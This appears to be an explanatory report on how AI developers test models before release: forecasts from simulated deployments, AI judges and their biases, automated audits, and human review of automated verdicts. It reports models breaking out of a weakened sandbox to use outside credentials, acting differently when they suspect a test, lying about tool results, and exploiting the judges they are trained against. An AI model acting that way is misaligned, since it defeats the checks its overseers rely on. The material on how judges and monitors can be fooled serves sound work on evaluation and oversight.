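OpenAI studied its own models with its own data. An AI grader's errors can also be hard to spot in this design. If the grader misses half the cases both before and after release, the forecast can still match the measured rate, even though both are half the true figure. The sample also leaves out business customers, users who do not let OpenAI use their data, conversations with attachments, and temporary chats, which people who want to misuse a model may well prefer.

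No outside group appears to have replicated the study, but OpenAI has tested how well outsiders could make such forecasts from public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replaced the private conversations with about 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. In the main study's version of this trial, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

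An outside evaluator could use WildChat to make a rough forecast for ordinary chat. Forecasts based on WildChat were far less accurate for behaviours linked to long tasks and tool use, which its short conversations rarely involve. Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge, and acknowledged that the judge might favour OpenAI's models. The larger obstacle is that outsiders cannot check how accurate their forecasts are, because only the developer sees what happens after release.

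Other companies simulate conversations before release. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how engineers at Nubank, a digital bank, test customer-service agents this way. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes, and the simulations have caught agents that failed to use their tools properly. The engineers use them to find faults and base the final decision on tests with real customers, so this work does not test the accuracy of OpenAI's forecasts.

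### A forecast without a threshold

A forecast of 36.5 harassing replies per 100,000 does not settle whether to release the model. OpenAI used the GPT-5.4 forecasts mainly to look for behaviours that were getting worse, and said it would have investigated a more substantial deterioration. The system card does not give a figure for how much deterioration would have been too much. OpenAI concluded that the release was unlikely to bring "very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior". After release, lying about tools rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000 replies. The March forecast for that behaviour may have been lower than the April one. Without a number for "very significant", nobody can say whether OpenAI's conclusion was wrong.

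OpenAI could turn the forecasts into a release gate by setting a limit for each behaviour, with a margin for error. If the limit for calculator hacking were 30 per 100,000, a margin for the typical 1.5-fold error would block any model with a forecast above 20. GPT-5.4, with a forecast of 1.7, would have passed and then exceeded the limit in real use. A margin for a 21-fold error would block any model with a forecast above 1.4. That would have blocked GPT-5.4, but it would also have blocked GPT-5.2 if its forecast had been accurate, even though its real rate of 11.0 was well within the limit.

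## AI models as judges in safety testing

OpenAI's forecasts depended on an AI judge, GPT-5 Thinking, whose errors could go unnoticed. Developers accept this risk because people cannot read a million conversations and ordinary software cannot tell whether an assistant has misled its user. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that in November 2026 Anthropic advised developers to check their AI graders against human experts.

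### From a single verdict to an automated audit

An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model with a long prompt. The prompt contains instructions on what to assess, a scoring guide that defines the possible verdicts, and the output to be scored. The judge then writes a verdict, often with a short explanation. The verdict may be pass or fail, a number, or a choice between two outputs.

Suppose an assistant tries to open a customer's calendar, gets an error message and tells the customer she is free on Tuesday. The scoring guide might define 1 as an accurate report, 5 as a careless mistake and 10 as a deliberate deception. Whether the judge gives a 5 or a 9 depends partly on how the guide defines "deliberate".

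An automated behavioural audit adds a second model, the investigator, which sets up situations for the candidate and questions it. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method Anthropic used for Mythos Preview in April 2026, describes 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions. The investigator can write the candidate's standing instructions, play the user and make up the results that tools return. It can also write the start of the candidate's reply, or rewind the conversation and try something else. A separate judge model then scores the candidate on roughly 30 aspects of its behaviour.

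For example, a session might start from the description "an assistant doing a company's accounts finds a hidden loss". The investigator plays the manager, supplies the false accounts and asks for a clean report. If the candidate refuses, the investigator can go back three messages and try a more sympathetic excuse. The judge reads the whole exchange and scores it on measures such as honesty and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic still relied on such an audit to assess Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and by then the audit also covered unauthorised hacking.

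The investigator can keep trying until the model misbehaves, so the share of audit sessions that go wrong is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI's deployment simulation is better suited to estimating that rate. An audit is more useful for finding rare faults, and for comparing models if the investigator pushes each one equally hard.

An automated audit can miss a fault because the investigator never provokes the behaviour or because the judge doesn't recognise it. If the investigator provokes a fault 70% of the time and the judge recognises it in 80% of those cases, the audit catches 56%. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a test of an earlier agent on models in which researchers had implanted specific behaviours. The agent found 7 of 10, but with so few cases its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere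 from about 35% to 93%.

The candidate may also realise that it is being audited. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model that Anthropic released in November 2026, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic also looked for suspicion that the model did not voice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

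cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is a good one. Anthropic could start by comparing misconduct in the 43% with misconduct in the rest, although the more artificial scenarios may also be the more tempting ones.

### Order, length and style

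Researchers have described faults in AI judges since they began to rely on them. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues summarise this work in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026). In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that language models tend to favour a position someone has stated over the truth. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models recognise their own writing and prefer it. Later studies measured how judges respond to order, length and style.

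The order of two replies can affect which one an AI judge rates as safer. If two models are equally safe but the judge picks the first reply in 60% of pairs, software that always puts the new model's reply first will make that model seem safer in 60% of comparisons. Random ordering brings the expected figure back to 50%, turning the bias into random error. Showing each pair in both orders also reveals which verdicts depend on the order, and the tester can count those as ties.

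Feuer and colleagues (2025), whom Brown's team cites, studied alignment tests and found that judges preferred long or polished replies and gave style more weight than substance. In a safety test, such a judge might mark down an adequate two-sentence refusal and pass a long reply that buries harmful instructions among warnings. A tester can check for this bias by padding a reply to twice its length without adding information, then comparing the two scores.

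Lee and colleagues (2025) found that judges penalise expressions of uncertainty. In an honesty test, an assistant that admits it is unsure whether a file was saved could therefore score worse than one that confidently claims it was. An automated release decision based on these scores would tend to favour the less honest assistant.

Training can make such faults worse. A model rewarded for pleasing a judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, much as GPT-4o learned to win users' approval. Wang and colleagues (2026) report that even judges designed to verify an agent's work become less reliable as training optimises a model against them.

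### Judges from the candidate's own family

Anthropic has tested whether Claude models score a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. The effect was below 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Sonnet 4.6 fell between those two models and Haiku 4.5.

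A shift of 0.2 is small, but it matters more if many transcripts have scores close to a cut-off. If scores range evenly from 5 to 7, lowering all of them by 0.2 moves 10% of the transcripts below a cut-off of 6.

The test also measures only the effect of the label. A judge that already recognises Claude's style would favour the transcript with or without the label, so the two scores would be nearly the same. To measure that kind of favouritism, a tester would need transcripts from several developers that experts had confirmed were of equal quality.

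A judge that shows no favouritism can still share the blind spots of the model it is judging. If two related models both learned that a dangerous dose of a medicine is safe, one will give the bad advice and the other will pass it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic's assessments on these grounds, arguing that when most of the evaluators come from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. thezvi had raised a similar concern in *Claude Opus 4.6* about how much of that model's evaluation Claude carried out. Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 to debug its own tests. Both criticisms describe a risk, and neither critic measured how many faults the shared assumptions had hidden.

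### A false note to a judge with tools

One apparent remedy is to let the judge check the facts, for example by opening a database or running a program, so that it does not have to rely on how convincing a reply sounds. Brown and colleagues tested whether this protects a judge from confirmation bias, using four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B.

Each judge received the full record of an AI agent's work and tools to inspect the result, then decided whether the agent had completed its task. The tasks came from five collections and included database changes, file handling, web research and software repairs. Automatic checks supplied the correct verdict. Each judge assessed each case three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with a one-sentence note in the prompt claiming, without evidence, that an expert had already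 reached the opposite conclusion.

The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the tasks, and it affected every judge on all five collections. In one case the judge confirmed, both with and without the note, that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, but it still failed the agent when the note was included.

This pattern, in which the judge reaches the right conclusion and then defers to the note, accounted for 75% of the harmful changes by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet. The other two models more often invented evidence or stopped looking too soon. Three AI models sorted the failures into these types, including Opus 4.7, which was also a subject of the study, though the researchers compared the sorting with a human annotator's.

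The two Claude judges were also more likely to change a correct verdict in cases they had investigated for longer. The correlations were weak, at 0.21 and 0.23. They don't show that investigation made the judges worse, because hard cases probably both take longer and leave more room for doubt, but longer investigation evidently did not prevent the judges from changing correct verdicts.

More confident notes had larger effects, as did notes that cited an expert rather than another AI judge. Even a hesitant remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the record overturned about 10% of correct verdicts. On four of the five collections, notes claiming failure did more damage than notes claiming success, which at a release gate would mean more false blocks than false passes. The reverse was true on the fifth, a set of software repairs.

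These verdicts were about whether a task was complete, and safety verdicts often leave more room for interpretation. But the experiment shows how a developer's bias could get into an automated test. Although an AI judge has no stake in a launch date, the people who write its prompt may have one to meet. If they mention that an earlier check found the model safe, that could be enough to change some verdicts, even if they only meant to be helpful.

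The researchers tried four remedies with Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often the note changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, and how often it did the reverse.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts made wrong | Wrong verdicts made right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
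| Written advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second check of each "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

Brown and colleagues are reluctant to hide earlier verdicts from a judge, because notes sometimes correct its mistakes. About a third of those corrections came from better investigation. Whether notes help overall depends on how accurate the judge is. If a judge is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, a note that contradicts it every time makes 144 correct verdicts wrong (18%) and corrects 60 wrong ones (30%), which leaves 716 right. With the one-line instruction, 784 are right, compared with 800 when there is no note.

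At these rates, the note helps only if the judge is right less than 62.5% of the time. In this example, a competent reviewer who disagreed with the judge would be right more often than the note, which is a reason to use the reviewer's opinion somewhere. A gate could have the judge record its verdict before seeing the reviewer's opinion, so that any change to the verdict is visible.

### From flagged replies to the true rate

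Even a judge without any of these biases will make mistakes, and for rare misconduct they can badly distort the measured rate. Two numbers describe the mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves alone. If both are known,

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

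Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, and flags 1.5% of a model's replies. The true rate is then (0.015 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or about 0.63%. In a sample of 10,000 replies, the numbers would be roughly as follows.

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 51 | 12 | 63 |
| Acceptable replies | 99 | 9,838 | 9,937 |
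| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

The judge wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable replies, but there are so many of them that two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. When the behaviour is common, the judge can instead underestimate its rate. If the same judge flagged 43% of transcripts, the formula would give a true rate of about 53%, because missed violations would outnumber false alarms.

The rates in OpenAI's forecasts were much lower still. OpenAI's judge flagged 63.4 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies as harassment. Even if every flag was wrong, the judge's specificity for harassment must have been above 99.9%. A judge with a specificity of 99% would have raised about 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 replies, making it useless for these forecasts. The low count does not show how many violations the judge missed.

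The correction is reliable only if the two numbers that go into it are accurate. Suppose experts label 300 acceptable replies and find that the judge wrongly flagged three of them. That gives a specificity of 0.99, but the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. At 0.2%, the corrected rate in the example would be about 1.6%. At 2.9%, the formula gives a negative number, so false alarms alone could explain every flag.

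More labels narrow this range, but they do not help if the judge makes different errors on the new model. Suppose the developer measured the judge's error rates on an old model, and the new one hides its violations better, so that the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40. If the true violation rate has also doubled to 1.27%, the judge still flags about 1.5% of replies, and the formula with the old error rates still gives an estimate of about 0.6%.

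A false rise is just as easy to produce. If the new model has a different writing style and the judge's specificity drops from 0.99 to 0.985, the corrected rate doubles to about 1.26%, even though the model behaves exactly as its predecessor did. A bias towards length or style could easily cause a change of half a percentage point. Comparing two models with the same judge therefore cancels out the judge's errors only if it makes the same errors on both.

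A developer can avoid reusing the old values by having experts label some of the new model's replies. In the example, they could read all 150 flagged replies and find the 51 real violations. This would show that the violation rate in the sample is at least 0.51%, whatever the judge's sensitivity. Finding the 12 missed violations is much harder, because they are among 9,850 unflagged replies. If the experts read a random 500 of those, they would more often than not find none.

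### Checking a judge against experts

Expert labels also help only if the experts agree with one another. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a two-stage validation in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. They first apply the method to how AI models report the news, but Forum AI, the company behind it, also intends it for areas such as healthcare and defence.

In the first stage, experts label the same replies separately, using written standards that senior specialists have helped to develop. The researchers measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

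α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

They require agreement between experts to reach an alpha of at least 0.67. If half the replies are acceptable, two experts who just meet this target will disagree on about one reply in six. When agreement is lower, senior experts look for ambiguous standards and revise them. After that, the standards stay fixed and engineers may change only the judge. This pre-commitment is useful because it stops the engineers from redefining a good reply as whatever the judge already accepts.

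In the second stage, the judge labels replies that the engineers did not use to build it, and the researchers compare its labels with the experts' agreed ones. The target is an F1 score above 0.70:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are right, and recall is another name for sensitivity. A target of 0.70 permits a lot of error. The table shows three judges that would all meet this target on a test containing 100 real violations.

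| Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 29 | 29 | 0.71 |
| 54 | 46 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0 | 85 | 0.70 |

The last two scores are just above 0.70 before rounding. F1 counts a missed violation and a false alarm as equally bad. That may be reasonable for grading news sources, but a judge that missed 46 violations in 100 would be unacceptable in a release gate for dangerous capabilities, which would need a separate minimum for recall.

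The F1 score also depends on how common violations are in the test. Goldfarb and colleagues include extra examples of rare categories, which gives a better estimate of how the judge handles them. But the judge in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, would have an F1 of 0.88 on a test with equal numbers of violations and acceptable replies, and only 0.48 on the 10,000 ordinary replies.

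An average across categories can hide even more. If 95 of 100 replies are acceptable, a judge that never flags anything scores 0.93 when the average weights each category by its size. The study's headline figures are averages of this kind, but the weighting does not seem to have raised them much. The unweighted figures were 0.85 instead of 0.86 for political neutrality, and 0.75 instead of 0.81 for classifying news sources.

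The experts' agreement was less firmly established than the judges' scores. Alpha was 0.72 for neutrality, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.83, so the true value could be below the target. For the direction of political bias, it was 0.65, below the target. The researchers called this promising, kept working on the standard and reported the judge's F1 of 0.79 anyway. A company that did the same when deciding whether to release a system would be making an exception to its own rule.

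They also compared their judge with two that coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, had built from a short description of the task without expert labels. In identifying bad news sources, the expert-guided judge agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The Codex version reached 0.30 and the Claude Code version 0.03. Expert guidance clearly helped, but the comparison favours it because the experts had defined what counted as a bad source and nobody had given the other two judges that definition. Across whole replies, even the expert-guided judge's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.37.

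A developer would also have to repeat this work for each kind of danger, with new experts and new standards. The researchers acknowledge that another equally qualified panel might have set different standards.

### Panels and judges from other developers

Adding judges is cheaper than adding experts. Suppose three judges each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, and err independently. In the sample of 10,000 replies, one judge catches 51 of the 63 violations and raises 99 false alarms, while a majority vote of the three would catch about 56 and raise only about three false alarms. If any one judge's flag is enough, the panel catches nearly all the violations but raises about 295 false alarms, so this rule makes sense only if people have time to check the flags.

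Using three copies of one model would help much less, since they would tend to make the same mistakes. Judges from different developers should differ more, but they can still share a weakness. The four judges in the confirmation-bias study came from three model families, and all four reversed correct verdicts after reading the false note. A panel whose members all read the same misleading note may therefore agree on a wrong answer.

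Using another developer's judge also means sending an unreleased model's outputs, possibly including dangerous ones, outside the company. The company can avoid this by running a model with published weights, such as Qwen3-235B, on its own computers. This judge also comes from a different model family than the candidate, but it may be less capable than the company's best model and miss violations that a stronger judge would catch.

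Some safety questions can be answered without an AI judge. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), where most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security, the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Software can check access records to determine whether a model opened a forbidden file, regardless of how the model describes its actions, but those records don't show whether the model stayed inside because it suspected a test.

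## People reviewing automated verdicts

Developers usually keep a person at the end of the process, partly to catch the mistakes that tests and AI judges make. This reviewer reduces errors only if they correct more wrong verdicts than they introduce. Researchers have studied how people review automated verdicts in medicine, aviation and government, and reviewers often fail in predictable ways.

### Accepting a wrong verdict

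Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% and 45% correctly. The difference between these rates overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions also improved accuracy, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

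People also tend to stop looking for problems when a machine raises no alarm. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulator. Students with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than students with no aid did. A clean safety test could have the same effect on a release panel, because it gives nobody a reason to investigate. In a follow-up study, students made fewer such errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy. This somewhat supports Ofcom's requirement that named staff sign a risk assessment, provided that somebody later checks whether they were right.

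Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, want researchers to take such biases seriously in government. Their three experiments in the Netherlands had more mixed results. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence, and they followed it no more often when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. The result held among 1,345 civil servants. Participants may still have given too much weight to both kinds of advice.

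The second experiment found a different problem. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made them more careful. A release panel can be selective in a similar way if confirmation bias leads it to look for flaws only in bad scores.

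### Distrust after a visible mistake

People can also reject an algorithm too readily. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Participants who had first watched a statistical model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to stake their payment on it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than a person. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made similar mistakes.

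The same researchers found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. Allowing small adjustments increased their willingness about as much as allowing large ones. That is useful for sales forecasts, but a release decision is a yes or a no, so a small adjustment can reverse it. If the pass mark is 95 and a reviewer may move any score by 2 points, the reviewer effectively decides every case between 93 and 97. Most disputes will be about cases in that range.

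Dietvorst's participants were wrong to abandon the model because it was more accurate than they were. Reviewers of a release gate seldom know whether their tests are more accurate than their own judgement, and Anthropic's staff had good reason to stop relying on tests that had become saturated.

### When a person and a machine do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, with a Hedges' g of −0.23. This is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, so the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of results from the better of the two alone.

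Martech Zone, a marketing site, wrongly reported that people and automated systems together did worse than "either working alone". The combination usually did better than people alone. A company that compares its reviewers' performance before and after they receive automated scores may therefore see an improvement and never discover that the scores alone would have done even better.

Combining people with an AI tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people using the AI 69%. In another, on classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, sums up the pattern as "Poor Performers Make Poor Supervisors".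 People who cannot do a task well are likely to have trouble telling when the AI has done it badly.

According to MIT Sloan (2024), combinations of people and AI often fell short on decisions and showed more promise on creative work. Release decisions belong to the less promising group. But most of the experiments used quick, repeated tasks with known answers, while a release panel may spend days on one model and never learn the right answer. If it never does, nobody can say whether the panel or its tests would do better alone, so the advice to leave the decision to the better one is hard to follow.

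*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a study of radiologists reading chest X-rays, suggests why pairing people with AI disappoints. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that a hospital would usually do better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

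In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He found that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to justify an algorithm that is not good enough to use. The reviewer may then get the blame when the algorithm fails. Green wants agencies to justify using the algorithm, show evidence that their reviewers can do their job, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before they start using it.

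A developer could measure how often reviewers catch faults by planting some in the reports they receive. If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted faults, they catch about 80% of faults like those. But they will know that tests are going on and may read more carefully than usual.

### Two checks on the same system

Suppose an automated gate and a human reviewer each catch 80% of unsafe systems and wrongly block 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either can block a release, an unsafe system gets through only if both miss it, so together they catch 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of unsafe systems and wrongly block 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of safe ones. If both must agree to block a release, they catch 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of unsafe systems and wrongly block 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of safe ones.

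| Arrangement | Unsafe systems caught | Safe systems wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 80% | 10% |
| Either can block, independent mistakes | 96% | 19% |
| Both must block, independent mistakes | 64% | 1% |
| Either can block, reviewer copies the score in three cases out of four | 84% | 12% |
| Either can block, reviewer always copies the score | 80% | 10% |

A reviewer who always copies the automated score adds expense and a false sense of security without improving the verdict. Most of the benefit of human review is also lost when the reviewer copies the score most of the time.

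If 10 of every 100 candidate systems are unsafe, letting either check block a release catches 1.6 more unsafe systems than one check alone, but also causes 8.1 more false blocks. This is worthwhile if a false pass is more than about five times as bad as a false block, and for severe harms it will be far more than five times as bad. If it is less than five times as bad, requiring both checks to block is better than relying on one.

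A company can adopt the "both must block" arrangement without meaning to. If reviewers look closely only at systems that fail the automated test, and can clear them for release, a system stays blocked only when it fails the test and the reviewers also reject it. In the example, this lowers the share of unsafe systems caught from 80% to 64%, even though the reviewers are as good as the test.

### Four designs

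The rules for using the reviewer can differ in what happens after a pass, after a fail, and when nobody has time to look.

| Design | After a pass | After a fail | If nobody reviews the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score advises | People decide | People decide | System waits |
| Score can only block | People decide | System stays back | System waits |
| People may override only towards caution | System goes out unless someone stops it | System stays back | System goes out if it passed |
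| People record their judgement first | People compare it with the score | People compare it with the score | System waits |

An advisory score works best when reviewers know something important that the test does not measure, such as Meehl's broken leg. They can correct mistakes in both directions, but they can also introduce them, as most of the bail judges did. A manager with a launch date can also pressure reviewers to explain away a bad score.

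A score that can block a release but not approve one is suited to harms that a company cannot undo. Under this rule, nobody may simply overrule the score when the test is broken. The developer has to show what was wrong with the test, fix it and rerun it under conditions set beforehand. Otherwise, the developer could use repairs to keep retrying until the model passes.

If people can override the software only towards caution, a system needs a pass from the software and no objection from the people. This differs from requiring both to approve when reviewers are too busy to check every case. Suppose they get to only half of the cases in the earlier example before the deadline. If unreviewed systems go out after a pass from the software, the process catches 88% of the unsafe ones and wrongly blocks 14.5% of the safe ones. If unreviewed systems wait, it catches 98% but holds back nearly 60%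 of the safe ones, at least for a while. A company that ships thousands of small updates will want to release them after the software's pass, but for a frontier model a delay is usually less harmful than releasing an unsafe system.

Recording a judgement before seeing the score protects the independence that the arithmetic depends on. It also leaves a record of how often the reviewer disagreed and whether the reviewer or the score was right. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) found that steps that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as deciding for themselves first, reduced overreliance more than explanations of the advice did. Participants liked these steps least, and the steps take longer. A reviewer who has not seen the scores cannot use them to decide where to look, and people may defend a verdict once they have written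 it down. The company still needs a rule for disagreements, so it has to combine this design with one of the other three.

All the cautious designs block more safe systems as the company adds checks. Five independent checks like those in the example, any of which can block a release, catch nearly every unsafe system but also block 41% of the safe ones. Going from one check to two raises the share of unsafe systems caught by 16 points. Going from two to three adds only 3 points and wrongly blocks another 8% of the safe systems. A time limit reduces the harm from mistaken objections. If a reviewer's objection lapses after ten working days unless a second group confirms it, a mistaken objection delays the release by two weeks instead of preventing it.

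### Mediating assessments

Reviewers can also be swayed by one another or by their own first impressions. Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a remedy, the mediating assessments protocol, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). The decision-makers first list the few separate questions that the decision depends on. Different people then answer each question from the facts, without knowing the other answers. The group discusses the answers one at a time, and only then forms an overall view.

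For a new AI model, the questions might be how much it would help an attacker, how well its safeguards resist attack, how often it oversteps its instructions, and how quickly the company could detect and stop harm. One team would answer each question and compare the model with earlier releases, for example by saying that its safeguards are weaker than those of three of the last four models. In the meeting, panel members would write down their own rating for one question, discuss it, and rate it again before moving to the next. Nobody would argue for or against release until the panel had rated all four questions.

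The protocol is meant to stop an early impression from influencing the panel's later judgements. If the panel hears at the start that the model is the best the company has built, it may interpret an ambiguous safeguard test more favourably. The protocol also separates disagreements about the facts from disagreements about how much risk to accept.

Kahneman tested the idea on army recruits in Israel in the 1950s. Interviewers rated six traits separately, then closed their eyes and gave an overall impression. That impression predicted the soldiers' later performance about as well as the sum of the six ratings, and both did much better than the army's earlier free-form interviews. Overall judgement was evidently more useful when interviewers postponed it. Kahneman could check the predictions against the records of thousands of soldiers. The protocol for company decisions rests mostly on this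 kind of evidence from interviews, but no developer appears to have published a trial of it on AI releases.

The separate ratings may also share a source of error. If all four teams rely on tests that the model recognised as tests, their ratings will all be too favourable, even if the teams worked independently.

### How much checking justifies automatic acceptance

For frequent decisions, experts can use a sample of their own judgements to find out when they can safely stop reviewing. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives a method for single AI-written answers. One model writes an answer and another scores it from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the answer goes out without human review. If not, the first model revises it, and if it still falls short after a set number of attempts, the task goes to a person.

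Before anyone uses the system, experts check a sample of the answers that would have gone out. For each combination of threshold and number of attempts, the method asks how surprising the result would be if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. With a limit of 5% and no errors in R answers, the probability is

p = 0.95ᴿ

After 45 answers without an error, p is just under 10%, which would be low enough to approve a single combination at 90% confidence. But testing many combinations makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck, so the method requires a smaller p for each. With the study's 30 combinations, 88 answers without an error would be enough to approve a combination that allows the full ten attempts. If no combination qualifies, people review everything.

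Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about financial reports. After 1,000 expert checks, the system could release only 2.5% of answers on average, because in 27 of 30 repetitions no combination had enough evidence. After 5,000 checks, it could release 24.17%, and about 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. A simpler rule released an answer once the scoring model had given it at least 0.95 five times in a row. This rule released 76.9% of answers, but 5.72% of those were wrong, which was above the limit. The "expert" checks used benchmark answers that the researchers had corrected, partly with an AI tool, so the study did not test how much real experts would disagree.

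A system needs more checks when its true error rate is closer to the limit. In a simulation, the number of checks rose from 600 to 16,300 as the gap shrank from 5 percentage points to 1. On the hardest financial questions, the strictest setting had an error rate of only 1.48%, yet 800 checks were never enough to approve it under a 5% limit.

A developer of frontier models cannot use the method on its releases, because 45 releases would take more than 11 years at four a year, and the guarantee holds only while the models and the scoring stay the same. The method suits Meta's product reviews better. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of Meta's "instant decisions" miss a serious risk, experts would need to re-examine about 600 of them, chosen at random, and find no such miss. Meta would have to repeat this whenever it changed the AI.

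### Who may override

Staff who have worked with a model know it best and can react fastest. But they depend on the company for pay and promotion, and those who objected to Bard's launch at Google could not stop it. A board can overrule a chief executive, as OpenAI's can under the company's framework, but it learns about the model late and mostly from management's reports. Outside evaluators gain least from a launch, but Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that they often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

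The power to hold a model back and the power to clear it need not belong to the same people. A company could let a senior safety researcher, the board or an evaluator each impose a short hold, and require two of them to agree in writing before anyone lifts it. This would make it harder for one person under pressure to approve a release. However, evaluators would be biased towards delay, since they would share the blame for a disaster but bear none of the revenue lost to a needless hold.

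### What the companies promised outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside it with access like an employee's. They are to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models and training processes are sound (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would adopt the approach too (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*), but neither company promised to let the evaluators stop a release.

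In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days later, Anthropic announced the consulting firm as an evaluator and acknowledged that many details were still undecided. It also stated that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility", which fits an advisory role for Accenture better than the power to block a release.

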